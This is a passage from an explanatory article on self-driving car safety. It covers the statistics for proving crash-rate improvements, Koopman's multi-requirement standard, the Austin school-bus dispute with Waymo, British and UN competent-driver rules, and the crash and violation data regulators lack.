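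Waymo already meets RAND's 75% threshold for injuries, but it has not been shown to meet it for deaths. The choice between a 10% and a 75% threshold now matters more for companies whose crash rates nobody can calculate.

A 10% improvement is also very hard to verify. By the formula for confidence intervals used earlier for the IIHS results, a fleet whose rate is 10% below the human rate needs enough crashes, n, that:

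0.9 × e^(1.96 / √n) < 1, so n is about 350

If people are in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles, a fleet with a 10% lower rate would be in one every 50 million. The fleet would have to drive about 17 billion miles, and be in about 350 fatal crashes, before regulators could confirm that difference. At its recent pace, Waymo would take about 90 years to drive that far. Regulators could have an answer after about 100 million miles if they used all police-reported crashes instead, but they would have to assume that deaths fall in proportion to crashes. Kalra noted that there was no accepted way to tell whether an automated car was safer than a human driver.

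More driving could also cancel a small improvement in safety. If cars were 10% safer per mile, total deaths would rise once people drove over 11% more. If cars were 80% safer, driving would have to increase fivefold to cancel the improvement. A reader of Koopman's article objected that extra trips also have value, since people take them for a reason, and that society already accepts some risk in exchange for mobility.

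Kalra said that the right threshold for regulators to allow self-driving cars probably lies "somewhere in between", rather than at the point where the cars first beat the average, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry. Cruise's driverless service ended because of a crash and the company's dealings with regulators, which supports her caution. Finding rare faults early may therefore help preserve the benefits that RAND estimated. At the time of the study, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, although RAND says that he and his employers had no influence on the study.

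In her reply to Zipper in The Argument, Kelsey Piper says it is a mistake to list things robotaxis do wrong without asking how often they do them. She would compare how often the cars do something dangerous that a person would not do with how often they avoid a danger that a person would not. For Waymo, the crash data show that the second is much more common. Cities also have to decide about Waymo in particular, and Piper worries that many people will die if officials act on doubts that the evidence does not support. She discloses that her wife works at Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.

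A lower crash rate is a strong argument against banning Waymo but a weaker reason to investigate the company less, because a city can let the cars operate and still insist that Waymo fix a fault.

### What Koopman wants besides a low average

Koopman accepts that automated cars should crash no more often than people do, but treats this as one requirement among several. His others include:

- Defensive driving: the car avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.
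- No transfer of risk: no identifiable group, such as pedestrians or children, faces substantially more danger than before.
- No unresolved defects of the kind that would normally lead to a recall.
- Obedience to traffic law, except where a reasonable driver would also depart from it.
- No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence.
- No increase in harm from the transport system as a whole, for instance by drawing people away from safer buses and trains.

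Koopman borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting anything that meets them all. A very good result on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. In his analogy, people in a sealed room need both air and water, and extra air does not help someone who has nothing to drink.

To show why a lower death toll might not be enough, Koopman imagines that automated cars replace all human drivers and annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. In his scenario, all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He does not expect this to happen, but doubts that anyone would find it acceptable.

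The example shows that it matters who is harmed. But going back to human driving would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, so the sensible response would be to keep the automated cars and urgently correct the one fault, perhaps keeping them away from schools until it is fixed.

In a second example, robotaxi passengers never die but three times as many pedestrians do. About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022, so the annual toll would be about 22,500, a little over half the present total of road deaths. Someone who considers only the total would have no reason to object, even though people too poor to ride in robotaxis would bear much more risk so that wealthier people could be safer.

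The average crash rate and the recall system can each catch problems that the other misses. Regulators need a specific defect to recall a car, so they do not recall one merely because it crashes more than others. Koopman imagines a city full of automated cars that all drive like the average 18-year-old. They might have no single fault that an engineer could fix, but they would make the streets more dangerous, and their crash rate would show it. A fault in how cars behave around school buses would barely affect the crash rate, but it could lead to a recall.

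Koopman's approach could keep a very safe fleet off the road for failing one requirement. A reader of his article on the NTSB's investigation pointed out that most drivers commit many traffic violations every day, and asked whether fewer deaths would be worth some rare new mistakes. Koopman partly addresses this by basing most of his requirements on what a reasonable person would do, so a fleet can meet them without driving perfectly.

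### Testing both arguments on school buses

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to suspend service for about eight hours on school days. If each of the company's 200 or so cars there drove 1,000 miles a week, the suspension would have removed perhaps a quarter of their 200,000 weekly miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.20 more serious-injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If they had driven all the missing miles:

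0.05 million miles × 0.20 = 0.01 extra serious-injury crashes a week

That is one about every two years. In return, the suspension would have prevented about 1.5 illegal bus passes a week. To break even on serious injuries alone, the chance that an illegal pass seriously injured a child would have to be:

0.01 ÷ 1.5 = about 1 in 150

The real chance that an illegal pass seriously injures a child must be far smaller than about 1 in 150, because at that rate the estimated 39 million illegal passes a year in the United States would seriously injure 260,000 children. This rough calculation supports Waymo's refusal. It omits two points in the district's favor: people would not replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty, and a Waymo passing a bus may be more dangerous than the average human driver who does so. Neither seems likely to change the result.

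The calculation also shows that a suspension would have done little harm, and it compares only stopping the cars with changing nothing. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Those measures would have kept most of the safety benefit, so the low average crash rate is not a reason to reject them.

The remaining disagreement is about who bears the risk. Waymo's passengers and other road users gained from the extra hours of service, while children getting off buses bore a risk that the law forbids. Someone who wants to minimise total injuries would accept that exchange if no less disruptive remedy existed. Koopman would not, because he does not think a benefit to one group makes up for an avoidable danger to another.

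Slotkin was more hopeful about school buses. He told NHPR's listeners that people pass buses illegally too, and that a software update can quickly correct a robot's mistake. He was right about people but too optimistic about updates, because a Waymo with the corrected software had passed a stopped bus 11 days before the broadcast. An update can reach every car quickly, but it fixes a fault only if engineers have understood it.

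Koopman proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend or restrict its service. In late 2025 Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, a distance that would take a person driving 12,000 miles a year about 167 years. Thresholds designed for one person would suspend nearly any large fleet immediately, so regulators would have to count violations per mile or per encounter with a bus.

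### Careful and competent driving

British law already judges people by how they drive, whether or not they crash. A driver is careless if their driving falls below what the law expects of a competent and careful driver. Yoshida and Koopman cite examples from the British police, such as running a red light by mistake, braking unnecessarily or turning into another vehicle's path.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this idea to software. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver, and for their use to make British roads safer overall. Regulators will be able to fine a company or withdraw its authorisation if its cars drive badly.

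The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without supervision. This provision directly addresses one possible cause of driver complacency. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and allow small pilot services from spring 2026.

The United Nations' rules use a similar standard. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. One of its models of a competent and careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels this far before it starts to slow:

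16.7 metres per second × 1.15 seconds = 19 metres

Engineers can then calculate which collisions such a driver would avoid and require the system to avoid them too. This makes part of the standard measurable but, like Waymo's model of the Santa Monica crash, it leaves out whether a careful person would have slowed down beforehand. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. It would require manufacturers to provide a documented argument that the system is safe, undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and report on how their vehicles perform in use.

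In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Smith and Wansley explain that NHTSA also finds it easier to investigate and recall vehicles than to write new rules. American oversight therefore depends especially on finding faults quickly after cars reach the road.

NHTSA's planned tests would bring the agency somewhat closer to the European approach. Koopman wants federal tests for school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He acknowledges that passing them would not prove a car safe, but says failing would keep a clearly incapable system off the road. If a car passed a test and then failed in the same situation in traffic, the agency would have a clearer basis for a recall. Waymo tested its cars with Austin's buses in a parking lot, but they drove past more stopped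 buses afterwards, which shows the limits of such tests.

SFCTA proposes letting companies expand in five stages, beginning with safety drivers and ending with unrestricted driverless service. At each stage, regulators would set limits such as how many cars a company could run, and where, when, how fast and in what weather they could drive. A company could advance only if it met targets for crashes, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews, and regulators could send it back if its performance worsened. This would be one way to find the middle course Kalra recommended. The targets are still placeholders, and the authority had to test its scheme on invented data because companies do not report enough real data.

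### Data that would expose hidden faults

Several of these proposals depend on information the public does not have. In a letter released in June 2026, Senator Markey told NHTSA that Tesla's use of misleading statistics had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The table lists the main additions researchers and officials have proposed, along with measures that would fill gaps described earlier.

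| Data | What it would allow | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage by month and place | Crash rates for every company, and quicker detection of a bad update | Waymo publishes some; no federal requirement |
| Mileage with and without a supervisor, in the car or remote | Separating the software's record from the human's | No federal requirement |
| Mileage by light, weather and speed limit | Tests for weaknesses such as driving at dusk | Not public in enough detail |
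| Encounters with school buses and emergency scenes | Failure rates for specific situations | Waymo gave regulators some answers, but key counts are not public |
| Traffic violations and blocked emergency crews | Warnings before anyone is hurt | No federal requirement; California's reports are heavily redacted |

Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month, location and type of supervision. They also want NHTSA to identify one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and forbid companies from redacting entire descriptions. Reports should state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. With these changes, outside researchers could calculate crash rates soon after each release of data, without spending months sorting reports by hand.

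Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious missing from Waymo's crash data, and that the law would let Waymo disclose much less. The public therefore depends on each company's goodwill for data the law doesn't require. His remarks are a good defence of Waymo's openness about crashes, but not of the lack of data on violations and encounters.

Counting encounters would produce useful answers much sooner than counting deaths. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a fleet illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, the fleet would need:

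3 ÷ (1 / 10,000) = 30,000 encounters without a violation

At the 5,000 encounters a week assumed earlier for Waymo, that would take six weeks. The regulator could repeat the count after each major update.

Companies might have less reason to look for violations if each one they reported counted against them, so regulators would need independent checks. A school district without cameras on its buses, for example, could report no violations because it had no way to see them.
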